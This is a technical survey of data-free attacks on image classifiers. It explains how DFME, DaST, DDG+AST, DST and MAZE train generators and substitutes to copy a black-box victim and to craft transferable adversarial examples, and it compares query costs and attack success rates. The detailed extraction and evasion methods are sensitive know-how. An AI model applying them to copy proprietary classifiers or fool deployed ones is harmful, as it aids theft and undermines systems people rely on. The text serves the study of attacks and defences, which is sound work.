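# Generator-based data-free attacks on image classifiers: how DFME and its successors compare on queries and attack success

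## What a data-free attack does and how it is scored

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or truck. Companies often sell access to a classifier without releasing it. Customers can send images and receive answers, but they cannot inspect the network or its training images. In a data-free attack, the attacker tries to copy the classifier with only this access and no real images like those used to train it. The attacker uses a network called the generator to turn random numbers into synthetic images, sends these images to the classifier (the victim), and trains another network (the substitute) to give the same answers.

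Older copying attacks used real images as queries, and their success depended heavily on which images they used. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) measured this on a victim that scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The substitute reached 93.5% when the queries came from CIFAR-100, a related data set, but at best 66.6% with pictures of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. Truong and colleagues add that the most valuable classifiers are often the ones whose images are hardest to collect. Synthetic queries are meant to remove the need for suitable real images, although researchers disagree on how much real data an attack may use and still count as "data-free".

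### The training loop

Most of these attacks run some version of the same loop. In the attack of Truong and colleagues, known by the initials DFME, it goes like this:

1. The attacker draws a vector of random noise *z*, and the generator *G* turns it into an image *x* = *G*(*z*).
2. The attacker sends *x* to the victim *V* and receives the answer *V*(*x*). This costs one query.
3. The substitute *S* classifies the same image. A loss function *L* measures the gap between *S*(*x*) and *V*(*x*), and the attacker adjusts the substitute's parameters to shrink it.
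4. The attacker adjusts the generator's parameters in the opposite direction, to widen the gap, so that the next images are ones on which victim and substitute still differ.

In one line, the attacker is solving

$$\min_{S}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L\big(V(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The fourth step avoids wasted queries, since an image on which the substitute already matches the victim provides little new information. The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. The generator's target here changes during training, because every improvement in the substitute changes which images are difficult, whereas a GAN's target, the distribution of the real images, is fixed.

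The attacker has to balance training the generator against training the substitute, because updating the generator too often leaves the substitute too few images to learn from. The generator can also suffer mode collapse, where it produces only a few kinds of image. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *DaST* that a generator without real data may cover only a handful of the victim's classes, in which case the substitute cannot learn the others. Much of the later work changes step 4.

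### Where the generator came from

The idea comes from knowledge distillation, a branch of model compression in which an engineer trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", for example so that the student can run on a phone. This normally uses the teacher's training images. Data-free knowledge distillation does without them when they are confidential or too numerous to pass on.

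In *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to make images that a fixed teacher classified with near certainty, that strongly activated the teacher's internal features, and that spread evenly over the classes. A student trained on these images reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.47% on CIFAR-100. The student had no influence on which images the generator made. In *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) objected that the images therefore could not adapt to what the student had yet to learn.

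To remedy this, they rewarded the generator for disagreement between teacher and student, as in the loop above. Micaelli and Storkey (2019) did the same in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, with one generator update for every ten student updates. Without any real images, their student reached 83.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.73% for its teacher. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, it reached 94.06%, compared with 95.88% when the same student was trained on all the real training images.

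The method works even though nothing forces the generator to make realistic pictures. In Micaelli and Storkey's runs, most of its images soon became high-frequency patterns that mean little to a human. They also found that different networks trained on CIFAR-10 put most uniform noise into the same class. This suggests that few decision boundaries (the surfaces where a classifier's answer switches from one class to another) lie far from real images. The generator would then find little disagreement there to draw it into regions where the teacher's answers are arbitrary.

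An engineer doing distillation owns the teacher and can compute its gradients, meaning how each output would change with each pixel. An attacker cannot. For the substitute's update this makes no difference, since the victim's answer does not depend on the substitute's parameters. The trouble is in the generator's update, which needs to know how the loss changes with the image:

$$\nabla_x L=\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\!\frac{\partial L}{\partial V}+\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\!\frac{\partial L}{\partial S}.$$

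The attacker can compute the second term but not the first, which requires the victim's gradient. Dropping the first term is risky. Fang and colleagues call the teacher's gradient "indispensable" early in training, because a student with random parameters gives no useful information about how to find hard images. The attacker can approximate the missing term from the victim's outputs at nearby inputs (a zeroth-order gradient estimate), which requires extra queries, or give the generator an objective that doesn't need the victim's gradient. The attacker cannot use rewards based on the teacher's internal features, like the one Chen and colleagues used.

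According to *CaBaGe* (2024), a later attack paper, distillation mostly aims for good performance from a small student or with little computation, whereas extraction aims to use few queries. A teacher's owner can easily query it again, but an attacker may have to pay for every answer, and millions of queries might attract attention.

### Copying the victim and fooling it

Attackers want a substitute for two different purposes. The first is the copy itself, which they could use or sell. This is model extraction, and Truong and colleagues state its goal as finding the substitute parameters that minimise

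$$P_{x\sim D_V}\big(\arg\max_i V_i(x)\neq\arg\max_i S_i(x)\big),$$

the probability that the two networks pick different classes for an image from the victim's own domain *D<sub>V</sub>*. The attacker has no images from that domain, so the loop minimises the loss on synthetic images and hopes that the match carries over.

The second purpose is to make the victim misclassify images. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but in a way that makes a classifier assign it the wrong class. The standard ways of crafting one need the classifier's gradients. The attacker doesn't have the victim's gradients, so they craft the example using the substitute's and send it to the victim.

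A substitute can do well on one aim and poorly on the other. On CIFAR-10, one of the substitutes that Zhou and colleagues trained was a very poor copy of the victim, classifying only 25.15% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Yet 59.71% of the adversarial examples they crafted on it with one common method fooled the victim.

### Crafting adversarial examples

The three standard methods all start from a real image *x* with true class *y* and follow the gradient of the substitute's loss, which measures how far its prediction is from *y*. They also share a perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a bound of 8/255 means each colour value can change by at most 8.

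The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. It moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(S(x),y)\big).$$

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several smaller steps of size α. BIM recomputes the gradient at each step and clips every pixel to within ε of its original value.

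Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses nearly the same update. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(S(x^{t}),y))\big),$$

where Π returns the image to the set of allowed changes. Under a per-pixel bound that is the same clipping as in BIM. The practical difference is that PGD usually starts from a random point within the bound instead of from the image itself.

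These formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the victim gives any wrong class. In a targeted attack, which is usually harder, the attacker picks the wrong class *t* in advance and changes the image to lower the loss for *t*. With BIM on the CIFAR-10 substitute just mentioned, Zhou and colleagues report a 20.22% success rate for targeted attacks, about a third of the untargeted figure.

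### Why the examples transfer

The substitute and victim are different networks, so it is not obvious why an image crafted on one should mislead the other. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed linearity as an explanation. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, and the weights have average size *m*, then shifting each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε*mn*. The total change grows with the number of pixels, even when the shift per pixel is tiny.

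Now suppose the attacker takes the signs from the substitute's weights. The victim's score changes by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^{V}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w^{S}_i).$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If ε = 8/255 and every victim weight has size *m*, a copy that matches all the signs gives a change of about 96*m*. A copy that matches only 60% of them still gives about 19*m*, while random signs would give roughly zero on average. A crude copy can therefore be good enough, provided that its wrong signs do not cancel out the right ones.

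Real networks are not linear, and the evidence for this account is partial. Goodfellow and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on simpler classifiers. When both the deep network and a linear-type classifier erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a strongly non-linear classifier. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the transfer but not all of it.

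Other work describes the same thing geometrically. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues found that an image lies, on average, further from a model's decision boundary than two models' boundaries lie from each other in the same direction. A step long enough to cross one boundary will therefore often cross the other. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that two untrained networks with random weights yield nearly perpendicular perturbations, so any alignment must come from what the networks learn.

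Transfer is not guaranteed, however. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an artificial data set on which a linear and a quadratic model were each easy to fool, but with different perturbations, so fooling both required combining the two. There is still no settled theory of why transfer occurs. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, describes the fundamental reasons as poorly understood. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), lists similar features, similar weights and similar boundaries as competing explanations, but cites a finding that models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, do not have similar weights.

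Attackers rely on the more modest claim that the transfer rate rises as the substitute matches the victim's decision boundary more closely. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, makes this claim, which implies that improving the substitute can help fool the victim. This seems right, but the match matters near the images under attack, and test accuracy is an imperfect guide to how close it is there.

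### The scores

A victim may return either a soft label, which is its full list of class probabilities (*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>K</sub>*) for *K* classes, or a hard label, which is only the top class. If a small change to an image moves the probability of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.69, an attacker can see the drop in a soft label but not in a hard label, which is still "cat".

The query budget is the maximum number of images the attacker may send. Truong and colleagues allowed 20 million for CIFAR-10, or 400 times the number of images in its training set. An attack may level off well before using its whole budget, as Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of how researchers evaluate copying attacks.

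Substitute accuracy and agreement both use *N* real test images, with *S*(*x*) and *V*(*x*) now standing for the top class. Accuracy compares the substitute with the true labels, and agreement (many papers call it fidelity) compares it with the victim:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[S(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{Agreement}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[S(x_i)=V(x_i)].$$

The attack success rate (ASR) uses *m* adversarial examples *x*′ crafted on the substitute:

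$$\text{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[V(x'_j)\neq y_j],\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{targeted}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[V(x'_j)=t_j].$$

An invented example shows how far the three can differ. A victim classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and substitutes A and B each classify 80 correctly. A makes the same ten mistakes as the victim, with the same wrong classes, and ten others. B correctly classifies the ten images that the victim gets wrong but misclassifies 20 that the victim gets right. The attacker crafts one untargeted example from each of the 90 images that the victim classifies correctly.

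| | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Images where victim and substitute are both right | 80 | 70 |
| Images where both give the same wrong class | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement | 90% | 70% |
| Adversarial examples that fool the victim | 54 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| ASR | 60% | 30% |

With a victim at 90% accuracy and a substitute at 80%, agreement can range only from 70% to 90%, and the table uses these two extremes. The ASR figures are assumed. Swapping them would change nothing else in the table, because results on clean test images do not determine where the decision boundaries lie around those images.

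ASR also depends on choices unrelated to the substitute. On the same CIFAR-10 substitute, Zhou and colleagues measured an untargeted ASR of 59.71% with BIM and 29.10% with PGD, at similar average perturbation sizes. The choice of images also matters, because the victim's ordinary mistakes count as successes if the attack includes images it already misclassifies. Zhou and colleagues attacked only images that the victim had classified correctly. Their denominator is every example they generated, whereas Oliynyk and colleagues' formula covers only examples that already fool the substitute. If many examples fail to fool the substitute, Oliynyk and colleagues' convention tends to give a higher ASR.

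### The benchmark data sets

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in 10 classes, each a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. It is the most common choice, used in 38 of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. A generator for Tiny ImageNet has to cover twenty times as many classes as one for CIFAR-10 and produce four times as many pixels per image.

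SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has over 73,000 training images of the ten digits, also at 32 by 32 pixels. It is by far the easiest of the four datasets to attack. Truong and colleagues queried an SVHN victim with random inputs, without a generator, and obtained a substitute with over 84% accuracy. A high score on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a generator is effective.

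## DaST and its successors: substitutes trained to fool the victim

DaST (data-free substitute training) is an attack that Zhou and colleagues published in 2020. They present it as the first method to train a substitute for adversarial attacks without any real images. They wanted the substitute to copy the victim mainly so that they could use it to craft adversarial examples.

An attacker can also fool a victim without a substitute, by sending it slightly different versions of one image until its prediction changes. This requires new queries for every adversarial example. DaST queries the victim only while training the substitute, after which the attacker can craft any number of examples without querying again.

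### How DaST trains its generator

DaST follows the loop described above, with a measure *d* of the gap between victim and substitute. For soft labels, *d* is the distance between the two lists of probabilities. For hard labels, it is the cross-entropy, which is large when the substitute gives a low probability to the class the victim chose. The substitute learns to reduce *d*. The generator learns to reduce

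$$L_G=e^{-d(V(x),\,S(x))}+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),n\big),\qquad x=G(z,n),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, *n* is a class number drawn at random, and α is 0.2.

The exponential term equals 1 when the two networks agree and falls towards 0 as the gap widens, so the generator lowers it by producing images on which they differ. Zhou and colleagues chose this form to keep training stable. Its slope with respect to *d* is −*e*<sup>−*d*</sup>, so the push towards disagreement is strongest when the networks agree and fades as the gap grows. With a loss of −*d*, the push would be equally strong at every gap.

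Disagreement alone does not prevent mode collapse, so Zhou and colleagues gave the generator a separate branch for each of the victim's classes, followed by shared layers. For each image, the attacker feeds noise *z* into branch *n*. The second term of the loss, the label-control loss, penalises the branch unless its image is classified as *n*.

Zhou and colleagues use the substitute's output to decide which class the image belongs to. The victim's output would be ideal, but the generator would then need the victim's gradient. They argue that the substitute's output approaches the victim's as training goes on. They also treat the victim's output in the exponential term as a constant, so the generator learns only from the substitute's part of the gradient.

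This requires only one query per image, but the generator depends on a substitute that starts out untrained. Early in training, branch 3 learns to make images that the untrained substitute assigns to class 3, and the victim may put all the branches' images in the same class. Even later in training, the two terms together favour images that the substitute puts in class *n* and the victim puts in another class. Zhou and colleagues expect the victim's predictions to become more varied as the substitute improves, which seems more likely for an easy victim than for a hard one.

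DaST has no fixed query budget. Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker can query freely, and they train until the substitute's accuracy and attack success rate stop rising. Measuring either requires real test images, which an attacker without data would not have. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) classify DaST's success rates as having a limit on perturbation but not on queries.

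### Results on MNIST

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images in greyscale, each 28 by 28 pixels. Zhou and colleagues attacked a small network with four convolutional layers, using a substitute with five. They compared DaST with a network of the substitute's design that they had trained on the victim's own training set. The untargeted success rates were:

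| Crafting method | DaST, soft labels | DaST, hard labels | Network trained on the real training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.76% | 35.74% | 59.72% |
| BIM | 96.36% | 64.61% | 85.70% |
| PGD | 53.99% | 23.22% | 37.93% |

Attack success fell more than the substitute's accuracy when the victim returned only hard labels instead of soft labels. Accuracy fell 14 points, from 97.82% to 83.95%, while the success rate with BIM fell 32 points.

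DaST's soft-label substitute surprisingly beat a network trained on the real images. The substitute learned from the victim's answers, while the other network appears to have learned from the data set's own labels, so the substitute's advantage may come from imitating the victim and not from the synthetic images.

The perturbations were also large. Zhou and colleagues report an average distance per image instead of a pixel bound, and for BIM with soft labels it was 4.81. If this is Euclidean distance with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a typical pixel changed by about 44/255. The corresponding distance for CIFAR-10 was 1.18, or about 5/255 per pixel on the same assumption.

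### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 the victim was VGG-16 and the main substitute was ResNet-50. (VGG and ResNet are two families of convolutional network, and the number in each name is its layer count.) The soft-label substitute, the poor copy described in the previous section, had an accuracy of 25.15% and a success rate of 59.71% with BIM. With hard labels, these fell to 20.35% and 28.42%. A ResNet-50 trained on the real CIFAR-10 images had a BIM success rate of 59.18%, practically the same as DaST with soft labels.

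These figures depend heavily on the choice of substitute. With soft labels and BIM, a VGG-13 substitute reached 93.13%, while a ResNet-18 reached only 31.70% despite a larger average perturbation. VGG-13's architecture is similar to the victim's, which might explain its success with BIM but not its result with FGSM, where it reached 6.87% compared with 39.63% for ResNet-50. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim would not know in advance which substitute to pick.

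### The Azure test and its query count

Zhou and colleagues also tested DaST on an example MNIST classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, which they ran as a web service. With BIM, 98.35% of untargeted examples fooled the classifier when DaST used hard labels, and 96.42% when it used soft labels. Soft labels usually do better, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to the simplicity of the victim, which was only 91.93% accurate, and to overfitting by the soft-label substitute. Because the victim was a tutorial model for an easy data set, these results are weak evidence about commercial classifiers in general.

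Later attacks are often compared with this test on the number of queries it used. *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives that number as 2 million, but Zhou and colleagues report 20 million for training. They add that the success rate levelled off after about 2 million queries with soft labels and 20 million with hard labels. The 2 million figure therefore fits the soft-label run, but the 98.35% result took ten times as many queries.

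Hard-label DaST's 20 million queries are a lot even compared with attacks that query the victim for every example. In the same test, the Boundary Attack, an existing attack of that kind, fooled the Azure model every time with an average of 671 queries per example. At that rate, 20 million queries would produce about 30,000 adversarial examples, or three for every image in the MNIST test set. Hard-label DaST would save queries only if an attacker wanted more examples than that.

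### More varied images, and images near the boundary

Zhang and colleagues argue that more queries would not fix DaST, because the adversarial training between generator and substitute is unstable and collapses even without a query limit. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* that DaST's generator grows with the number of classes, so CIFAR-100 would require 100 branches.

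Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Data*, kept DaST's losses but changed the training images. In their view, DaST teaches the substitute to match the victim's outputs but doesn't make their decision boundaries similar enough for adversarial examples to transfer. Later papers call their two-part attack DDG+AST.

Diverse data generation (DDG) replaces the branches with one generator for all classes. It turns each class number into a vector of learned values, from which it computes a scale and a shift, and applies these at each of the generator's five upsampling blocks. The same network can then make different images for different classes. Two further losses encourage variety:

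- An extra network tries to recover the noise and the class from the finished image. If the generator ignored the noise and made the same image every time, this would be impossible.
- Within each batch, the generator learns to make images of different classes produce dissimilar outputs from the substitute.

In adversarial substitute training (AST), the attacker uses the current substitute to craft adversarial examples from the synthetic images at each step, then trains the substitute on both. A small change can move such an example into another class, so it must lie close to one of the substitute's decision boundaries. Comparing the two networks' outputs on these examples shows whether the victim has a boundary in the same place. The attacker must make extra queries to get the victim's outputs for them.

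Wang and colleagues report untargeted success rates of 42.31% with soft labels and 26.92% with hard labels on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 victim, using PGD with a perturbation bound of 8 (presumably out of 255). In their own run of DaST, the corresponding rates were 32.45% and 19.34%. The choice of substitute mattered less than in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Six substitutes, from the early, fairly simple AlexNet to ResNet-34, all scored between 39.78% and 49.28% with soft labels.

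Most of the improvement seems to come from more varied generated images. On CIFAR-100 with soft labels, a plain generator that received the noise and class number together reached 8.27%. Adding the three parts of DDG one after another raised this to 31.27%, and then adding AST raised it to 35.48%. Adding them in a different order could change how much each appears to contribute, but DDG's gain of 23 points is much larger than AST's gain of about 4.

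Sun and colleagues dispute one of these ingredients, pushing the classes apart. They argue that this moves synthetic images away from the decision boundaries, where the substitute has most to learn, and that the generator should make the classes more alike. Their attack scores higher, but it also uses a few thousand real images, so the comparison does not show who is right.

### A substitute that changes its structure

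The next attack from the same lead author, *DST* (dynamic substitute training), focuses on the substitute rather than the images' class labels. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2022) object that earlier attacks fix the substitute's architecture before the attacker knows anything about the victim. They also object to assuming that the attacker knows the number of classes, although a soft label reveals this because it has one entry per class.

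DST builds its substitute from residual blocks, the components of a ResNet. Each block adds a correction to its input, so the network still works if the input skips the block. A small gate before each block averages the incoming features, computes a score from the result, and runs or skips the block based on that score. Training adjusts the gates along with the rest of the substitute. For the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 victim, a ResNet-34 substitute ended up skipping 55.9% of its blocks.

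DST also changes the measure of the gap. For a batch of images *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>B</sub>*, it compares the two networks' answers to each image and also the distances between answers:

$$d=\alpha_1\sum_{j=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}\big(V(x_j),S(x_j)\big)+\alpha_2\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(A^V,A^S\big),\qquad A^V_{jk}=\lVert V(x_j)-V(x_k)\rVert,$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far two lists of probabilities differ, MSE is the mean squared difference, and *A<sup>S</sup>* holds the same distances for the substitute. If the victim gives similar answers to two images, the substitute should as well. The generator tries to increase *d*, without a label-control term.

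On the VGG-16 victim, DST reached 58.21% with PGD and soft labels, compared with 56.25% for the same paper's rerun of DaST. The gates brought a clearer benefit, raising the range of scores across four ResNet substitutes of different depths from 43.28–54.83% to 55.61–58.21%. With the gates, an attacker who chose the wrong depth would therefore lose little.

According to *DST*, its attack on the Azure example model took 9 million training queries, compared with 15 million for DDG+AST and 20 million for DaST. Even 9 million is 150 times the number of images in the MNIST training set.

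The untargeted CIFAR-10 results from each attack's own paper are:

| Attack | Victim | Substitute | Crafting method | Perturbation | ASR, soft labels | ASR, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | BIM | average distance about 1.2 | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| DaST | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | PGD | average distance 1.1 | 29.10% | 17.80% |
| DDG+AST | AlexNet | VGG-13 | PGD | bound of 8/255 | 55.76% | 29.44% |
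| DDG+AST | VGG-16 | VGG-13 | PGD | bound of 8/255 | 42.31% | 26.92% |
| DDG+AST | ResNet-18 | VGG-13 | PGD | bound of 8/255 | 46.82% | 23.38% |
| DST | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | PGD | no bound stated | 47.20% | – |
| DST | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | PGD | no bound stated | 58.21% | – |
| DST | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | BIM | no bound stated | 64.90% | – |
| DST | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | PGD | no bound stated | 54.93% | – |

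### Why these papers report attack success and not accuracy

The result tables in *Delving into Data* and *DST* contain no substitute accuracies. *Delving into Data* gives as a reason that a more accurate substitute may be worse at fooling the victim. With PGD and soft labels, a substitute trained on the victim's real training images fooled the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 victim only 23.15% of the time, compared with 42.31% for the substitute trained on synthetic images. The paper suggests that real images may produce a more accurate classifier but a weaker attack because they are too few and too alike to show where the victim's boundaries lie.

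This is a reasonable argument for putting ASR first, but the paper gives no accuracy figures to support it. Without them, it is also hard to compare these attacks with DFME, whose main aim is an accurate copy.

Zhou and colleagues did report both scores, and their results suggest that accuracy still carries some information. The table pairs each substitute's accuracy with its untargeted success rate using BIM:

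| Victim | Soft labels: accuracy, ASR | Hard labels: accuracy, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 97.82%, 96.36% | 83.95%, 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16 | 25.15%, 59.71% | 20.35%, 28.42% |
| Azure example model | 79.35%, 96.42% | 90.75%, 98.35% |

For each victim, the more accurate substitute also fooled it more often, including on Azure, where the hard-label substitute was the more accurate one. This did not hold across victims, since the 79.35% accurate substitute on Azure had a far higher success rate than the 83.95% accurate one on the MNIST network. Three pairs are not much evidence, but they suggest that accuracy can help an attacker choose between substitutes for the same victim, though it is of little use for predicting how easily a different victim can be fooled.

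## DFME and MAZE: training the generator with estimated gradients

DaST's generator learns only from the substitute's part of the gradient, because the attacker cannot compute how the victim's output changes with the image. Two attacks from 2020, MAZE (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) and DFME, use extra queries to estimate the missing part. Both follow the basic training loop without a label-control loss and aim to produce an accurate copy of the victim.

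Both also need soft labels. *Protecting Model Confidentiality for Machine Learning as a Service* (Truong, 2021), the master's thesis of DFME's first author, states the assumptions that the victim gives a valid answer to every query and that no system is in place to detect the attack.

### Estimating a gradient from the victim's answers

To find out how the loss changes with one pixel value, an attacker could raise that value slightly, query the victim again and see how far the loss moves. For a CIFAR-10 image this would take 3,072 extra queries. DFME and MAZE shift all the values at once, in a few random directions:

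$$\hat\nabla_x L=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\varepsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i .$$

Here *L*(*x*) is short for *L*(*V*(*x*), *S*(*x*)), each *u<sub>i</sub>* is a random direction of length 1, ε is the step size (0.001 in both attacks), and *d* now stands for the number of values in the image. The attacker needs one query for the original image and one for each of the *m* shifted copies. A step along *u<sub>i</sub>* gives only the part of the gradient in that direction. Over all possible directions, these parts average 1/*d* of the true gradient, so the factor *d* restores its full size.

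This method, called forward differences, is a kind of zeroth-order gradient estimate. Both attacks apply it to the whole loss, although the attacker could compute the substitute's contribution to the gradient exactly. If a victim model returns gradients as explanations of its predictions, the attacker may not need an estimate. *MEGEX* (2021) studies this case.

The chain rule then turns the estimate into an update for the generator's parameters θ<sub>G</sub>:

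$$\hat\nabla_{\theta_G} L=\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}\right)^{\!\top}\hat\nabla_x L .$$

The attacker owns the generator and can compute the first factor exactly. Kariyappa and colleagues found it impractical to estimate the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters directly, because there are millions of them and the number of queries grows with the number of values to estimate. Estimating the gradient with respect to the image instead leaves 3,072 values to estimate.

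DFME's generator ends in a hyperbolic tangent function, which keeps every pixel value between −1 and 1. Shifting the finished image could push some values slightly outside this range, and the victim might reject it. Truong and colleagues therefore shift the values just before this function, so that every query is a valid image.

A step of length 0.001 spread over 3,072 values changes a typical value by less than 0.00002, whereas one brightness level in an ordinary image file is about 0.008 on the same scale. The experiments therefore rely on a victim model that accepts unrounded pixel values and returns its probabilities to many decimal places, and a commercial service might do neither.

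### How good the estimate has to be

With so few directions, the estimate is very poor. When *m* is much smaller than *d*, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is roughly √(*m*/*d*). On CIFAR-10, the angle is about 89 degrees with one direction and 87 degrees with ten, while an estimate at 90 degrees would give no information about the true gradient.

DFME estimates the gradient from a single direction, *u*. If the loss falls along *u*, the formula reverses *u*, so a small enough step always raises the loss. To test how much the correct sign matters, Truong and colleagues flipped the sign of the estimate at random half the time, and the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above 20%. When the signs are correct, the errors of individual estimates presumably cancel out over thousands of batches while the small correct part accumulates, whereas random signs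 make the correct part cancel out too.

This partly answers Fang and colleagues' claim that the teacher's gradient is indispensable early in training. The generator needs some information about the victim, but that information can be very imprecise.

More directions give a better estimate but leave fewer queries for the substitute. Suppose that in each round the attacker updates the generator *n<sub>G</sub>* times and the substitute *n<sub>S</sub>* times, with equal batch sizes. Each image costs *m* + 1 queries in a generator update and one query in a substitute update, so the share of the budget that trains the substitute is

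$$r=\frac{n_S}{n_S+(m+1)\,n_G}.$$

DFME uses *n<sub>S</sub>* = 5 and *n<sub>G</sub>* = 1. With *m* = 1, 5 of every 7 queries (71%) go to the substitute. With *m* = 10, 5 of every 16 (31%) do. In DFME's batches of 256 images, a round with *m* = 1 uses 1,792 queries, so a budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,000 rounds.

Truong and colleagues measured how many queries each setting took to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column is this query count multiplied by the substitute's share.

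| Directions *m* | Substitute's share of queries | Queries to reach 85% | Of these, images that trained the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 10.04 million | 7.2 million |
| 3 | 56% | 10.02 million | 5.6 million |
| 5 | 45% | 16.33 million | 7.4 million |
| 8 | 36% | 13.80 million | 4.9 million |
| 10 | 31% | 20.00 million | 6.3 million |

The last column moves up and down between 5 and 7.4 million as *m* grows. It would fall steadily if a better gradient led to much more useful images, so most of the extra queries seem to help very little. The total is also higher for five directions than for eight, which suggests that chance differences between runs affect these figures. The table supports using few directions, but it doesn't show whether one is better than three.

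Truong and colleagues also suggest a hybrid in which the attacker first trains a rough substitute on whatever real images are available, then refines it with the generator. The substitute would give the generator a useful signal from the start.

### Why DFME compares logits

The other main choice is how to measure the gap. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>K</sub>* into probabilities with the softmax function:

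$$V_i=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{v_j}} .$$

Most work on distillation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two lists of probabilities. DFME uses the ℓ<sub>1</sub> distance between the victim's logits *v<sub>i</sub>* and the substitute's logits *s<sub>i</sub>*:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}V_i\log\frac{V_i}{S_i},\qquad L_{\ell_1}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lvert v_i-s_i\rvert .$$

KL becomes less useful for training as the substitute improves because its gradient shrinks. The slope of KL with respect to the substitute's logit for class *i* is *S<sub>i</sub>* − *V<sub>i</sub>*. If the victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, the slope has size 0.10 when the substitute gives 0.60, but only 0.01 when it gives 0.69. The slope of the ℓ<sub>1</sub> loss has size 1 in both cases.

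Logits also preserve differences that probabilities compress. In a two-class problem, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are nearly equal, but the corresponding gaps between the two logits are 6.9 and 9.2.

What matters for the generator is the slope with respect to the image. Truong and colleagues write *V<sub>i</sub>* = *S<sub>i</sub>*(1 + δ<sub>i</sub>), so that δ<sub>i</sub> is the relative gap for class *i*, and show that when the gaps are small

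$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\sum_i\delta_i\,\nabla_x(V_i-S_i),\qquad \nabla_x L_{\ell_1}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,\nabla_x(v_i-s_i),$$

where σ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the victim's logit for class *i* is larger than the substitute's and −1 if it is smaller.

As the substitute approaches the victim, the weight δ<sub>i</sub> of each class in the KL gradient shrinks to zero, while the weight σ<sub>i</sub> in the ℓ<sub>1</sub> gradient keeps its full size. A generator trained with KL would therefore get a weaker training signal just when the remaining disagreements are hardest to find.

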